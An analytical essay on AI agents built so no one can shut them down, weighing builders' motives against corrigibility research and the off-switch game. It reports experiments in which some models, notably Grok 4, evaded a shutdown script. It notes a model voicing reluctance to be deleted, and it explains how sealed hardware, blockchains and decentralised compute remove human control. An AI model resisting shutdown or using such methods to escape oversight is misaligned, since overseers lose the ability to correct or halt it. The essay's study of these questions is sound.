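# AI agents deliberately built without an off-switch, and the objection from corrigibility

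## Corrigibility, off-switches and agents built without them

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions over many steps, with tools such as accounts, code and money. Agents browse the web, write and run software, trade and do freelance work, sometimes for long stretches with hardly any supervision. Nearly all of them have an off-switch, meaning a working way for a person or organization to halt the agent, whatever it would prefer. Often nobody set out to build the switch, and it exists because someone rents the computer the agent runs on and can stop renting it.

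A few developers deliberately build AI agents without an off-switch. These agents hold their own keys and money inside sealed hardware or on blockchains, and the aim is to prevent any single party, including the developer, from taking them over or shutting them down. They are usually called "unstoppable agents", though people disagree about how well any existing agent fits the name. Safety researchers have spent more than a decade studying corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept, and not hinder, correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. The disagreement between these developers and safety researchers is hard to follow without distinguishing an agent's willingness to stop from a person's ability to stop it, and without knowing roughly how technology can remove that ability.

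### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

The term dates from October 2014. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), a blog post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, announced a paper on the subject, which appeared at a workshop the following January. In it Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it goes along with whatever its creators see as a correction, even though a rational agent has, by default, incentives to resist. (The colleagues were Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong.) They ask at least four things of such a system:

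1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any agent that it builds must therefore be corrigible too.

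An agent can have a default incentive to avoid being switched off without anything like a fear of death. Suppose it chooses the action with the highest expected score on a numerical measure of outcomes, called its utility function. For almost any such function, the agent will score higher if it keeps running than if somebody switches it off. Soares and colleagues did not think this was a problem for the software of 2015, which a programmer could stop and rewrite. They thought it would become one once an agent was capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building successors that have no button.

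To study the difficulty in miniature they imagined an agent with a single shutdown button. Its utility function should make it shut down when someone presses the button, give it no reason to prevent the press and none to cause it, ensure that any agents it builds obey the button as well, and otherwise leave it to get on with its work. Recent formal research, such as *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), still starts from these five requirements. An obvious design gives the agent its ordinary score, v, if nobody presses the button, and a fixed score, c, for shutting down if somebody does. The expected score is then

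P(no press) × v + P(press) × c

and everything hangs on c. Say that v is 10 and that a press is as likely as not. If c is 2, an honest agent expects a score of 6. An agent that gives up one point of v to deceive its programmers, and so cuts the chance of a press to 10%, expects 8.3. If c is 50, the temptation runs the other way: the honest agent expects 30, while one that gives up a point to alarm its programmers into pressing the button, with 90% success, expects 45.9. Neither trick pays when c is also 10. Soares and colleagues prove the general form of both failures.

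Proposals known as utility indifference try to make the two scores match. In notes reprinted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI's researchers point out that the scores can stop matching because an agent's prospects change as it works. After a setback, the score it expects from continuing (v) falls below the score it gets for being shut down (c), so a press of the button would raise its score. *Human Control* (2023) adds that an agent indifferent to shutdown has no particular reason to keep the shutdown apparatus working, or to avoid building agents that ignore it. Soares and colleagues concluded that even this small problem was still wide open.

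*The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) defines the problem as designing an agent that (1) shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, (2) does not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and (3) otherwise pursues goals competently. Without the third condition the problem would be trivial, since a program that does nothing satisfies the other two. Thornley notes that corrigibility also requires the agent to repair the button, let people modify the agent, and ensure that any agents it creates behave the same way. Thornley's theorems apply to a wider class of agents than the 2015 theorems do. One of them shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence the button later, which is a problem because patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

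*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) changes the second condition by dropping the ban on causing a shutdown request, because an agent might do well to encourage one if its actions are about to lead to catastrophe.

### Willingness and means

Thornley calls an agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when we want it to. The term covers two separate facts, whether people have a means of shutting the agent down and whether the agent is disposed to respond to it. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which presumably does not know that anybody could switch it off and could not prevent it, so its preferences, if it has any, make no difference. For a more powerful agent, Thornley requires a button that always works and stays within human control, and an agent that always responds to the button. Most research on corrigibility concerns the agent's disposition.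 *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, defines corrigible conduct for the case where "safe shutdown procedures are already designed and ready to execute". Somebody has to supply those procedures, even if the agent is well disposed.

Experiments show how a language model can resist shutdown and still have a working off-switch. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models maths problems, and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) managed to keep answering between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the figure to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. It is unclear how much unwillingness this shows, because the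 models had orders to finish the problems, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by spelling out how to comply. Even if the models were unwilling, the experimenters could have ended the process from outside at any time.

| | Somebody has a working off-switch | Nobody can reach the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to stop | A coding assistant that drops its task on request, on a server that its developer rents | A trading agent whose model would stop on request, inside a sealed program that relays no requests to it |
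| Unwilling to stop | Grok 4 in the test above, evading a shutdown script on a machine that the experimenters control | The same sealed trading program, around a model that evades shutdown |

The right-hand column is an idealisation, since real agents resist shutdown to different degrees. An agent in the upper cell that met all four of the 2015 conditions would try to restore the missing switch, or would at least report that it was missing. An agent that does neither can be willing only in the weaker sense that it would stop if a request reached it. A sealed agent that reads its public messages and stops when people ask still has no off-switch, because the outcome depends on the agent's choice, and an off-switch works whatever the agent chooses.

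An agent also doesn't need to be very intelligent to belong on the right. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) distinguish autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without continuous human direction, from what they call sovereignty, which means that in practice no one can end the agent unilaterally. Sovereignty in this sense depends on the infrastructure the agent runs on, so a program that follows a few rigid rules can be highly sovereign, while a brilliant agent on an ordinary cloud account is not.

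### What a developer normally holds

Different people may control the five parts of a deployed agent, three of which are the model, the agent program and the memory. The model is the trained network that picks the next action. Many agents use a rented model, sending text to an AI company's servers and getting text back, and the company can cut off the service. The agent program is ordinary code that gives the model instructions and results, reads its reply and carries out the action. The agent's developer writes this code and can change it. The memory is the stored record of what the agent has seen and done, which the developer can normally read and edit. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) suggests that for agents based on language models, the memory and the control loop matter more to the agent's identity than the model does, because somebody may replace the model from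 one cycle to the next.

Keys and accounts let the agent act on the world. On a blockchain, anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a secret number, can sign payments from that wallet. Elsewhere, the agent needs logins. The developer usually issues these credentials and can revoke them. Finally, the agent runs on a host machine, typically a server rented from a cloud company, which either the developer or the company can shut down.

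A sponsor who controls all this can easily end the agent by stopping the process or revoking the credentials, as Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe. Their paper, *Self-Sovereign Agent*, is about agents that pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement, whether or not anybody released them on purpose. An agent no longer depends on a sponsor's money once its expected revenue at least covers the cost of running the model, plus tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts. But it still runs on a particular host, and whoever shuts down that host disables the agent, however much money it has.

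These holds on an agent are of three kinds. One can read its state, steer it (by changing its code, its instructions or its access to money), or stop it. They correspond roughly to three long-standing distinctions in computer security: confidentiality prevents reading, integrity prevents steering, and availability prevents stopping. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI and blockchain technology can do for each other, finds that different technologies provide different subsets of these properties.

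### Which technology removes which lever

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. Engineers often call a program inside one an enclave. An operating system can ordinarily inspect and change the programs running on it, but a TEE prevents this for the enclave by encrypting its memory and blocking access from outside code. The main customers are cloud users who want to process private data on machines they do not own. TEEs now extend to AI chips, so the model itself can run sealed along with the program around it. Nvidia's version became generally available in June 2024, and Allen and colleagues put the slowdown for a language model with eight billion parameters at under 7%.

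For an agent, the important detail is where its keys come from. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative study of agents whose owners have died, describes agents that generate their keys inside the TEE, so that nobody, including the deployer, can extract the keys, inspect the agent's state or sign in its place. The makers of an agent named TEE_HEE used this method to lock themselves out of its accounts for as long as it ran. A deployer who can't read the agent's state can still steer it if the sealed program has a back door, because code that accepts commands from its author will go on accepting them inside a TEE.

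The same hardware can also be used to keep control of an agent, because the program running inside it determines who is locked out. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) discusses signing services such as Turnkey, which hold the key in a TEE away from the agent and sign only requests that satisfy a set of rules. It recommends that such services include revocation, key rotation and kill switches.

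Outsiders therefore need to know which program that is. They can find out through remote attestation, which *SGX-LKL* (2019) describes in three steps for Intel's chips. The processor computes a hash of the enclave's contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change, then signs the hash and sends it to the party that asked. If the code is public, anyone can compute the expected hash and compare. Attestation does not block anyone by itself, but with it the developer can no longer swap in an altered program unnoticed, or keep a back door while denying that there is one. This is the basis of provable independence, meaning evidence outsiders can use to check that no human is secretly directing an agent's actions. Attestation identifies the code but does not show that it behaves well, and people who supply the agent's inputs can still influence what it does.

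A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in agreement, and a smart contract is a program on that ledger that all of those computers run and check. Hu and Rong explain that once a contract is in place, no single party, including its author, can modify or terminate it unless the author wrote in that power. An agent's money can therefore be governed by rules that its developer cannot change. Contracts also work well with TEEs. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes a scheme in which a contract acts only on requests that come with a valid attestation from approved code, so a developer who tampers with the program can no longer use the wallet. The contract prevents the developer from steering the agent through its money and rules, and it removes one way of stopping the agent, which is freezing its funds.

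A ledger does little to stop people from reading what is stored on it, since most ledgers are public. The agent also cannot run on the ledger. Every validating computer repeats every calculation, which makes computation there so expensive that, as Allen and colleagues note, heavy work has to happen elsewhere. The agent therefore has to run on an actual machine, which has an owner.

Sealed hardware does not prevent that owner from stopping the agent. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technology, states that nothing can prevent an adversary who controls the operating system from ending a TEE by "simply stopping the machine". Enclave designers accept this. In *Sanctorum* (2018), which presents security software for enclaves, the operating system cannot modify an enclave's state but can destroy the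 enclave. An enclave also has no direct access to the network or to files, as *HPCCFA* (2026) explains, and relies on an ordinary program on the untrusted host to carry its messages. Even without destroying the enclave, the owner can block that program, which leaves the agent able to compute but unable to act. So a developer who seals an agent inside a server in the developer's own office gives up the ability to direct what the agent does (steering power) and keeps only the ability to halt it (stopping power).

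To take away the power to stop an agent as well, builders use decentralised compute, which is computing capacity rented from many independent machine owners through a protocol, with no company in charge. Smart contracts match jobs to machines and pay the owners in tokens. Hu and Rong give io.net, Render and Phala as examples; Phala also uses TEEs, so that owners cannot see what they are running. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another speculative design, attributes the "unstoppable" quality of such agents to decentralised compute in particular. Each owner can still unplug their own machine but not anyone else's, which helps the agent only if something restarts it elsewhere with its keys and memory intact. Qu and colleagues describe this requirement as a race in which new copies must start up faster than people take the old ones down.

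Suzuki's own agent shows that a developer can give up a lot of control and still have an off-switch. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, tied to a test version of the Solana blockchain, and since 2 August 2026 nobody has been able to change the contracts that govern it. But it continues only while the blockchain is running, its account contains funds, a host computer produces a cryptographic proof for each step, and the holder of a designated key signs the data it receives. The operator controls the host and the key, and can therefore halt the agent by stopping the host or refusing to sign the data.

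Suzuki also lists what would undo these holds. An agent that could spend its own earnings would no longer depend on whoever funds it, and a committee could replace the single data key. Suzuki says that keeping the agent's own key in an enclave would end the host operator's control, but elsewhere describes an enclave as protection for a single host and says that strong resistance to halting needs several hosts. The second, more cautious account is the one that fits what Michaud and colleagues say about switching off the machine. Suzuki calls the present halt conditions "load-bearing for safety" and wants a mechanism in place for a committee to vote to pause the agent before anyone adds both independent earning and self-replication.

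## Why some builders want agents that nobody can stop

Suzuki treats the control that people still have over an agent as a safety measure. Many people who build agents on blockchains see that control as a defect, because someone with access to an agent's internals may be secretly running it, and outsiders have no way to tell. Their initial argument has little to do with shutdown.

### The hidden operator

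Truth Terminal, an account on X, shows where the suspicion comes from. Its posts came from a version of Llama 70b, an openly available language model, that the account's creator, Andy Ayrey, had trained further on his conversations with Anthropic's Claude Opus. In 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin to help it "escape into the wild", according to a viral post quoted by the Daily Dot. An unknown person then created a joke cryptocurrency, $GOAT, based on a mock religion that the account promoted, and the account's wallet received about 1.93 million tokens. On 20 October 2024, at $0.52 each, they were worth a million dollars, and people began calling Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

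Humans did more of this than the story suggests. Lazar (2024), in *Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, reports that Ayrey filtered out racist posts and chose which messages the agent replied to, and that the agent could move money only through him. Ayrey told Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, that he selects among branches of the model's output. According to Protos' *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*, Ayrey credited the bot with creating a website and co-registering a domain name, but it had done neither. Ayrey presumably also set up the wallet, according to the blog amistrongeryet, because a program that only posts on Twitter cannot open one.

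Ayrey described much of his own role openly, but outsiders had to take his word for where the model's part ended and his began, and they had money at stake. Lazar recounts that the price of $GOAT plunged when somebody wrongly concluded from a spelling mistake that Truth Terminal was not an AI. The same doubt arose about Moltbook, a social network supposedly reserved for AI agents. Schneier's *On Moltbook* quotes a report that people posing as bots had written many of its most popular comments.

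### TEE_HEE

A developer who holds an agent's password can post in its name or delete its posts without anyone noticing. Nous Research, an AI developer, calls this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. Promising to forget the password doesn't help, because people cannot forget things on purpose. On 29 October 2024, a team from Nous Research, Teleport and the Ethereum research group Flashbots launched TEE_HEE, an agent meant to prove that its developers were not posting for it.

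The wallet was the easy part, since the program could generate its own key inside the enclave. An X account is harder, because X gives people who lose their passwords several ways back in. The program had to close all of them:

1. The developers gave the program the address and password of an email account from a provider that allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that there was none, generated a new password inside the enclave and changed the old one.
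2. Using its own browser, it logged in to X and changed that password as well. It linked the X account to the email account from the first step, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out every other session.
3. It obtained an access token from X, which let it post without going through the browser. From then on it posted every thirty minutes.

As soon as the program reset the password, the hardware produced an attestation that included a hash of the whole virtual machine and the name of the X account. The published code requests an attestation with that name only after it has taken over the account. Anyone who checked the attestation could conclude that this code had run on genuine Intel hardware and had locked its developers out.

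Other people still had some power over the agent. X could suspend its account. The model also ran outside the enclave, through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to language models, and the team said it trusted OpenRouter to do this faithfully. The attestation therefore ruled out the developers secretly writing the posts, but not someone at OpenRouter doing so.

The developers had also kept two safeguards. Seven days after launch, the program printed the credentials to a log that the human administrator could read, so that the administrator could recover the account or pass it on to another AI. The agent also ran on a single machine, which the team pointed out it could unplug. The developers therefore gave up control of the account for a week, but they could switch off the agent at any time. The experiment demonstrated provable independence, but not the full freedom suggested by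 the announcement, which talks of setting a "pet rock" free in the digital wilderness.

Investors quickly took an interest. Phala, whose software framework TEE_HEE ran on, reports in *truth of AI Agent* that somebody with no connection to the agent or its creators launched a token called $TEE thirty-four minutes after the team announced the agent. Phala, which sells this kind of hosting, describes agents in TEEs as "unruggable". In a "rug pull", the people behind a crypto project disappear with the investors' money, and an agent that keeps its keys from its developer is meant to make that impossible.

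### What builders told interviewers

The fullest evidence about motives comes from Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*. They interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most were developers or founders at companies in decentralised computing and blockchain finance, along with a few researchers and an investor. They also drew on ten recorded talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on AI agents and Ethereum, whose speakers included Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

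Trust was the main motive. One developer said that people trust an agent in financial markets because the agent holds the keys, so no human can suddenly sell off its assets. Another said that the only way to assure depositors that an agent has no back door was to run it in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and prove each decision cryptographically. The creator of a social app valued being able to see an agent's votes and payments on a public ledger, and liked that an agent keeps carrying out a policy when the people around it come and go. Hu and colleagues also found that builders were motivated by privacy, resistance to censorship and community ownership, in which a group, rather than a company, governs an agent as a shared resource.

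Of these motives, only resistance to censorship requires an agent that outsiders cannot stop. Trusting an agent with money requires that nobody can secretly steer it, and privacy requires that the machine's owner cannot read the agent's data. Community ownership requires that no single member controls the agent, but the community as a whole may want to redirect it or shut it down.

The same people had serious doubts. The developer who trusted agents because they hold their own keys also warned that agents can set themselves harmful goals, and likened the risk to keeping nuclear codes in a vulnerable database. Another, who said that AIs would not trick people as humans do, wanted human "counselors" who could veto unusual or risky actions, and thought it very hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good and would not restart elsewhere. The creator of the social app said that agents there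 post material that violates the community's norms, and that nobody can delete it. The developer who called TEEs the only cure had built a kill switch into Spore.fun, an experiment with agents that breed, to stop any agent whose market value fell for two weeks.

The sample is small, and Hu and colleagues found most of it through personal contacts, so it may over-represent like-minded people. Most participants also build agents, so their claim that depositors will trust only a sealed agent is a supplier's view of what customers want.

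Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of such an agent, because it leaves a human in central control. That is true if the purpose is to free the agent from all human power, but much less clear if it is to stop a human from faking the agent's decisions or taking its money.

### Giving up an option to make a promise credible

The builders' concern with trust has a respectable basis in game theory. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Thomas Schelling recalls an idea he had as a graduate student, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has to believe it will fight. When Schelling shared the 2005 prize in economics, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* summarised the point by saying that a party can gain by "overtly worsening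 its own options". The move must be overt because it only works if the enemy knows the bridge is gone. An agent's operator can use attestation to show others that it has given up the power to stop the agent.

The same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose an AI agent holds payments in escrow for freelance work. A client deposits the fee, the agent judges whether the work matches the description, and it pays the freelancer or refunds the client. If a thousand clients deposit $1,000 each, the agent holds $1 million. The operator charges 1%, and the money turns over once a month, so the operator earns $10,000 a month. An operator who could seize the deposits would immediately gain as much as 100 months of fees.

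Say that safe escrow is worth $50 to a client, or $40 after the fee. If p is the chance that the operator takes the money, using the service makes sense for the client only if

(1 − p) × $40 > p × $1,000

which means that p must be below about 3.8%. A client who puts the risk at 5% expects to lose $12 and stays away. The operator may be perfectly honest, but without a way to prove it the business earns nothing. If the operator seals the agent so that nobody can redirect the money, and clients can verify this, p falls to roughly zero and they come. The operator has lost only the option to steal, and has gained $10,000 a month.

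This argument is strong, but it mainly supports giving up the power to steer the agent. Clients fear that the operator will take their deposits, and an operator who can only halt the agent cannot do that. The power to halt can still be abused. If a halt freezes the deposits, the operator can hold $1 million for ransom. If a halt triggers automatic refunds instead, a dishonest client could receive the finished work, have a friendly operator stop the agent before it pays the freelancer, and get the money back. An operator can therefore steer the agent to some extent by choosing when to halt it, although requiring several independent people to agree to a halt would make this harder.

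Clients can also lose money through the agent's mistakes. Hu and colleagues point out that sealing an agent does not make its language model reliable. Suppose that sealing the escrow agent eliminates theft by the operator but leaves a 2% chance that somebody tricks the agent into giving a client's money away, and nobody can reverse the payment. A client still expects to gain $19.20. At 4%, the client expects a small loss. Whether sealing benefits clients therefore depends on whether they have more to fear from the operator or from the agent's mistakes.

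### The off-switch as a power that people can abuse

Some builders object to the off-switch itself because whoever controls it has power over everyone who relies on the agent. That could be a careless owner, a hostile buyer of the company or a repressive government. A government might, for example, want to stop an agent that publishes documents it is trying to suppress, or one that pays dissidents' legal costs. If the developer can stop the agent, the government can order the developer to do so. Schelling's point applies here too, with the state in place of the opposing army, because a developer who has no means of stopping the agent cannot comply.

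This argument does require an agent that nobody can stop, or at least one that a government could stop only with great effort, since resistance to shutdown is a matter of degree. Attestation alone doesn't help here, because a censor can shut the agent down openly and doesn't need to steer it secretly.

Removing the off-switch protects an agent that runs a fraud as well as one that publishes leaks, and Allen and colleagues warn that people may deploy unstoppable agents maliciously. The argument for such agents holds only if people would do more harm by misusing off-switches than the agents would do without them. That is plausible for a small publishing agent under a dictatorship, but harder to believe as a general rule, especially for agents that can cause serious damage.

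Developers may also have a less public-spirited reason to give up the switch. One person Hu and colleagues interviewed said that their team had not launched a particular coin but controlled whether the agent kept running, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". A developer who reads the law this way might hope to avoid responsibility by giving up control. A court might not agree, since Hu and colleagues consider it largely unresolved who is responsible for such an agent.

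The *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* applies the argument to relatives instead of governments. In this speculative design, a living person drafts instructions in a long interview with an AI, and can revise and rehearse them in a simulation. After the person's death is confirmed, an agent would receive money and memories and carry out the instructions indefinitely, spending no more than its endowment earns. One participant wanted an agent to keep their social media photos looking good forever. Another wanted grandchildren to send the agent cryptocurrency, as an offering to an ancestor, to pay for its computing. The project only drafts and simulates these wills and has activated none of them.

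Someone who leaves an agent to carry out their instructions after death can't defend it, and the heirs may prefer to have its money. The design therefore has to prevent anyone from rewriting the instructions, and it can include an off-switch only if the person agreed to it while alive, such as one that requires a court's confirmation or a vote of descendants.

Its designers say they are unsure whether this is desirable. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts, and we can read *The Trial* because Brod refused. A faithful agent would have burned them. "Trust was the safety valve", they write, because trustees and courts could adapt a dead person's instructions to the needs of the living. The law has long limited how much control the dead can keep through trusts, and an agent that no court could reach would escape those limits.

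### Agents that own themselves

Some builders go further and think that AI systems should own themselves. Nous Research describes TEE_HEE's accounts as the agent's "property" because it considers true property to be whatever one can independently defend. Its post presents AI systems as genuine subjects with their own values and a right to refuse requests that conflict with their interests. The team also calls its agent a pet rock and a meme, so it is hard to know how seriously to take this. Still, the idea differs from the others because the agent itself is supposed to benefit, whereas the escrow argument is that sealing an agent benefits its users.

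An AI system can own accounts as long as nobody else can use them, but to own itself it seems also to need protection from being switched off, because its ownership is not very secure if somebody else may do that at any time. So if the argument works at all, it supports resistance to stopping as well as to steering. But it depends on AI systems having interests that shutdown could harm. Sealing a program in hardware is no evidence that it has such interests, and its own statements are weak evidence. Ayrey told Agnew that the model behind Truth Terminal had produced messages about not wanting him to delete it and being sad when he turned it off. Ayrey found this unsettling, but he also described such models as good simulations of people and saw a deep risk in believing that they have souls.

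Lazar reports that Ayrey intended to give Truth Terminal legal authority over its wallet. Hu and colleagues describe a charitable trust that he considered setting up to hold the agent's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development until it behaved more responsibly.

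## The objection that removing the off-switch reverses the aim of corrigibility research

Ayrey's trustees would have been able to correct Truth Terminal when it misbehaved. Nobody can do that for an agent that is out of everyone's reach, and the main objection to building such agents is that some of them will need correcting. In terms of corrigibility, the objection has four premises:

1. The goals that developers give a capable agent may be wrong.
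2. The error may come to light only after the agent has started work.
3. To correct it, people need both an agent that accepts correction and a working means of correcting it.
4. Developers of unstoppable agents remove the means on purpose.

If all four are true, an unstoppable agent with the wrong goals will keep pursuing them, and its developers will have created the situation that corrigibility research is meant to prevent.

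Allen and colleagues make a similar argument without mentioning corrigibility. Their definition of an unstoppable agent covers both agents that somebody releases on purpose and agents that escape from a restricted environment and copy themselves. The reward signals that developers use in training often fail to capture what they want, so even an agent with a benign purpose may do damage. They leave to future research the question of how anyone could detect and stop such an agent on infrastructure where no single party has the power to intervene. At least one online critic objects more bluntly that builders treat the ability to unplug an AI as a fault to fix, when it may be the last safeguard.

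Few AI developers would dispute that an agent's goals can be wrong. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists misaligned goals as one of three broad kinds of risk. Its example is an assistant that deletes every file when a user asks it to "clean up my desktop". Thornley points out that goals can also go out of date. An agent may do what people wanted when they built it, and keep doing it after they have changed their minds. With a shutdown button, they could retire it and build another. That option matters more the longer an agent is supposed to run, and some builders want theirs to run indefinitely.

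How likely an error is to stay hidden until deployment depends on the agent. A programmer can check almost all of a short contract that pays out on a fixed date in advance, but a language model is much harder to check. Thornley describes how an agent's reluctance to tamper with its shutdown button might be strong enough throughout training but too weak when the agent meets a greater opportunity than any it met there. A bad reputation is little help because, as Allen and colleagues note, an agent gets one only after it has done harm. On an ordinary platform, the operator can then suspend the agent or reverse a fraudulent payment, but a blockchain has no operator and its payments are final.

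The fourth premise describes what some developers are trying to do, regardless of how far they succeed. It isn't true of every sealed agent. TEE_HEE's developers, for instance, could still have halted it, though not repaired it. Halting is a crude form of correction, but it limits the damage while people work out what went wrong. The objection is therefore mainly about the ability to stop an agent.

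### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent can benefit from having an off-switch if it wants what its user wants but isn't sure what that is.

Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount U to the human. U may be negative, and the robot does not know it. The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for example by disabling the switch. It can announce what it would like to do and wait. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either presses the switch or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot's aim is to do well by the human:

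| Robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

If the human knows U and chooses rationally, they press the switch only when U is negative. A robot that waits therefore takes the good actions and avoids the bad ones, so waiting has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)], while acting at once has an expected value of E[U]. Waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is almost certain that its action is good.

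Suppose the robot estimates a 95% chance that its action is worth 10 to the human and a 5% chance that it is worth −100. Acting at once is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Waiting is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, because the human will block the action in the bad case. So by the robot's own estimate, the switch is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5.

The result depends on why people press the switch. If they pressed it at random, the robot would learn nothing from a press and could never gain by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to lightning, but a press by a rational human is evidence that the action was a mistake. Their approach relies on that evidence, whereas utility indifference at best leaves an agent with no preference either way.

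Real people make mistakes, and the argument weakens as they make more of them. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability m, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

9.5 × (1 − m) − 5 × m = 9.5 − 14.5m

which beats 4.5 as long as m is below about 34%. This robot should defer even to a fairly unreliable person. But if it were 99.9% sure that its action was good, it should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows quite well what it should do, the toddler does not, and it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off-switch.

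They also work out the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting is then

σ² × (how sharply the human's chance of approving rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human has good judgement, and less when it is confident or often overruled. Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as sending signals about their preferences, and again finds that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too sure of those preferences and knows the human is irrational.

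Developers can't solve the problem just by making robots very unsure of themselves. A robot with no idea what people want can't pick out anything useful to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. The game also treats the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide. So the game does not prove that uncertain agents will accept shutdown in practice, but it does show that the switch can be valuable to the agent too. If nobody can respond, the robot has to choose between acting on its best guess and switching itself off, so a well-meaning robot that was unsure of itself would want the switch back.

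### What a builder has to show

The same numbers can be used to calculate what a developer loses by removing the switch. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and people never press the switch by mistake. If they press it in time in half of the bad cases, the expected harm falls from 5 units to 2.5, and the agent's expected value rises from 4.5 to 7. In the second row of the table, the good outcome is ten times as large and the bad one is a hundred times as large.

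| Good outcome / bad outcome | No switch | Switch used in time half the time | Perfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 / −100 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| +100 / −10,000 | −405 | −155 | 95 |

An agent without an off-switch is still worth running when the stakes are small. It succeeds just as often when the stakes are large, but then it does far more harm than good on average, and even a switch that works half the time would not make it worth running.

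Having no switch may bring benefits of its own, such as customers who would not trust the agent otherwise. So a developer who wants to remove it has to show that

benefit of having no switch > chance of error × chance that somebody would use the switch in time × loss averted

When the comparison is with the half-reliable switch, the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 in the first case and 0.05 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 250 in the second.

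Builders claim resistance to censorship as one benefit of removing the off-switch. In the first case, good outcomes contribute 9.5 to the agent's expected value, so preventing wrongful halts is worth more than 2.5 if a censor would otherwise stop more than about 26% of the good runs. In the second case, good outcomes contribute 95, so the benefit could not reach 250 even if the censor would have stopped every good run. The argument from censorship therefore fails when the possible harm is large enough relative to the possible good.

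The agent has to pass the test and also be better than no agent. In the second case, a benefit of 300 would justify removing the half-reliable switch, but the agent would still be worth −105.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the inequality makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. One person might argue that the loss averted is small because today's agents can do little damage, while another might argue that the switch does little good because nobody would notice a problem in time. The chance of error is particularly hard for developers to estimate, since they would presumably fix any error they could foresee.

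A developer can also reduce the possible loss without keeping a switch. Allen and colleagues suggest spending caps, limits on how often an agent can make payments, and circuit breakers that automatically suspend its permissions if it spends unusually fast. If a cap held the loss in the first case to 20, removing the half-reliable switch would add 0.5 to the expected loss instead of 2.5. These measures work only on harms that somebody thought to measure, so a cap on payments would do nothing about an agent that defames people.

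### Survival and resources

The loss that an off-switch could prevent may also grow over time because of instrumental convergence. This is the tendency of agents with very different final goals to find the same intermediate goals useful, especially staying in operation and acquiring resources. Allen and colleagues say this tendency compounds the risk from unstoppable agents with imperfect goals.

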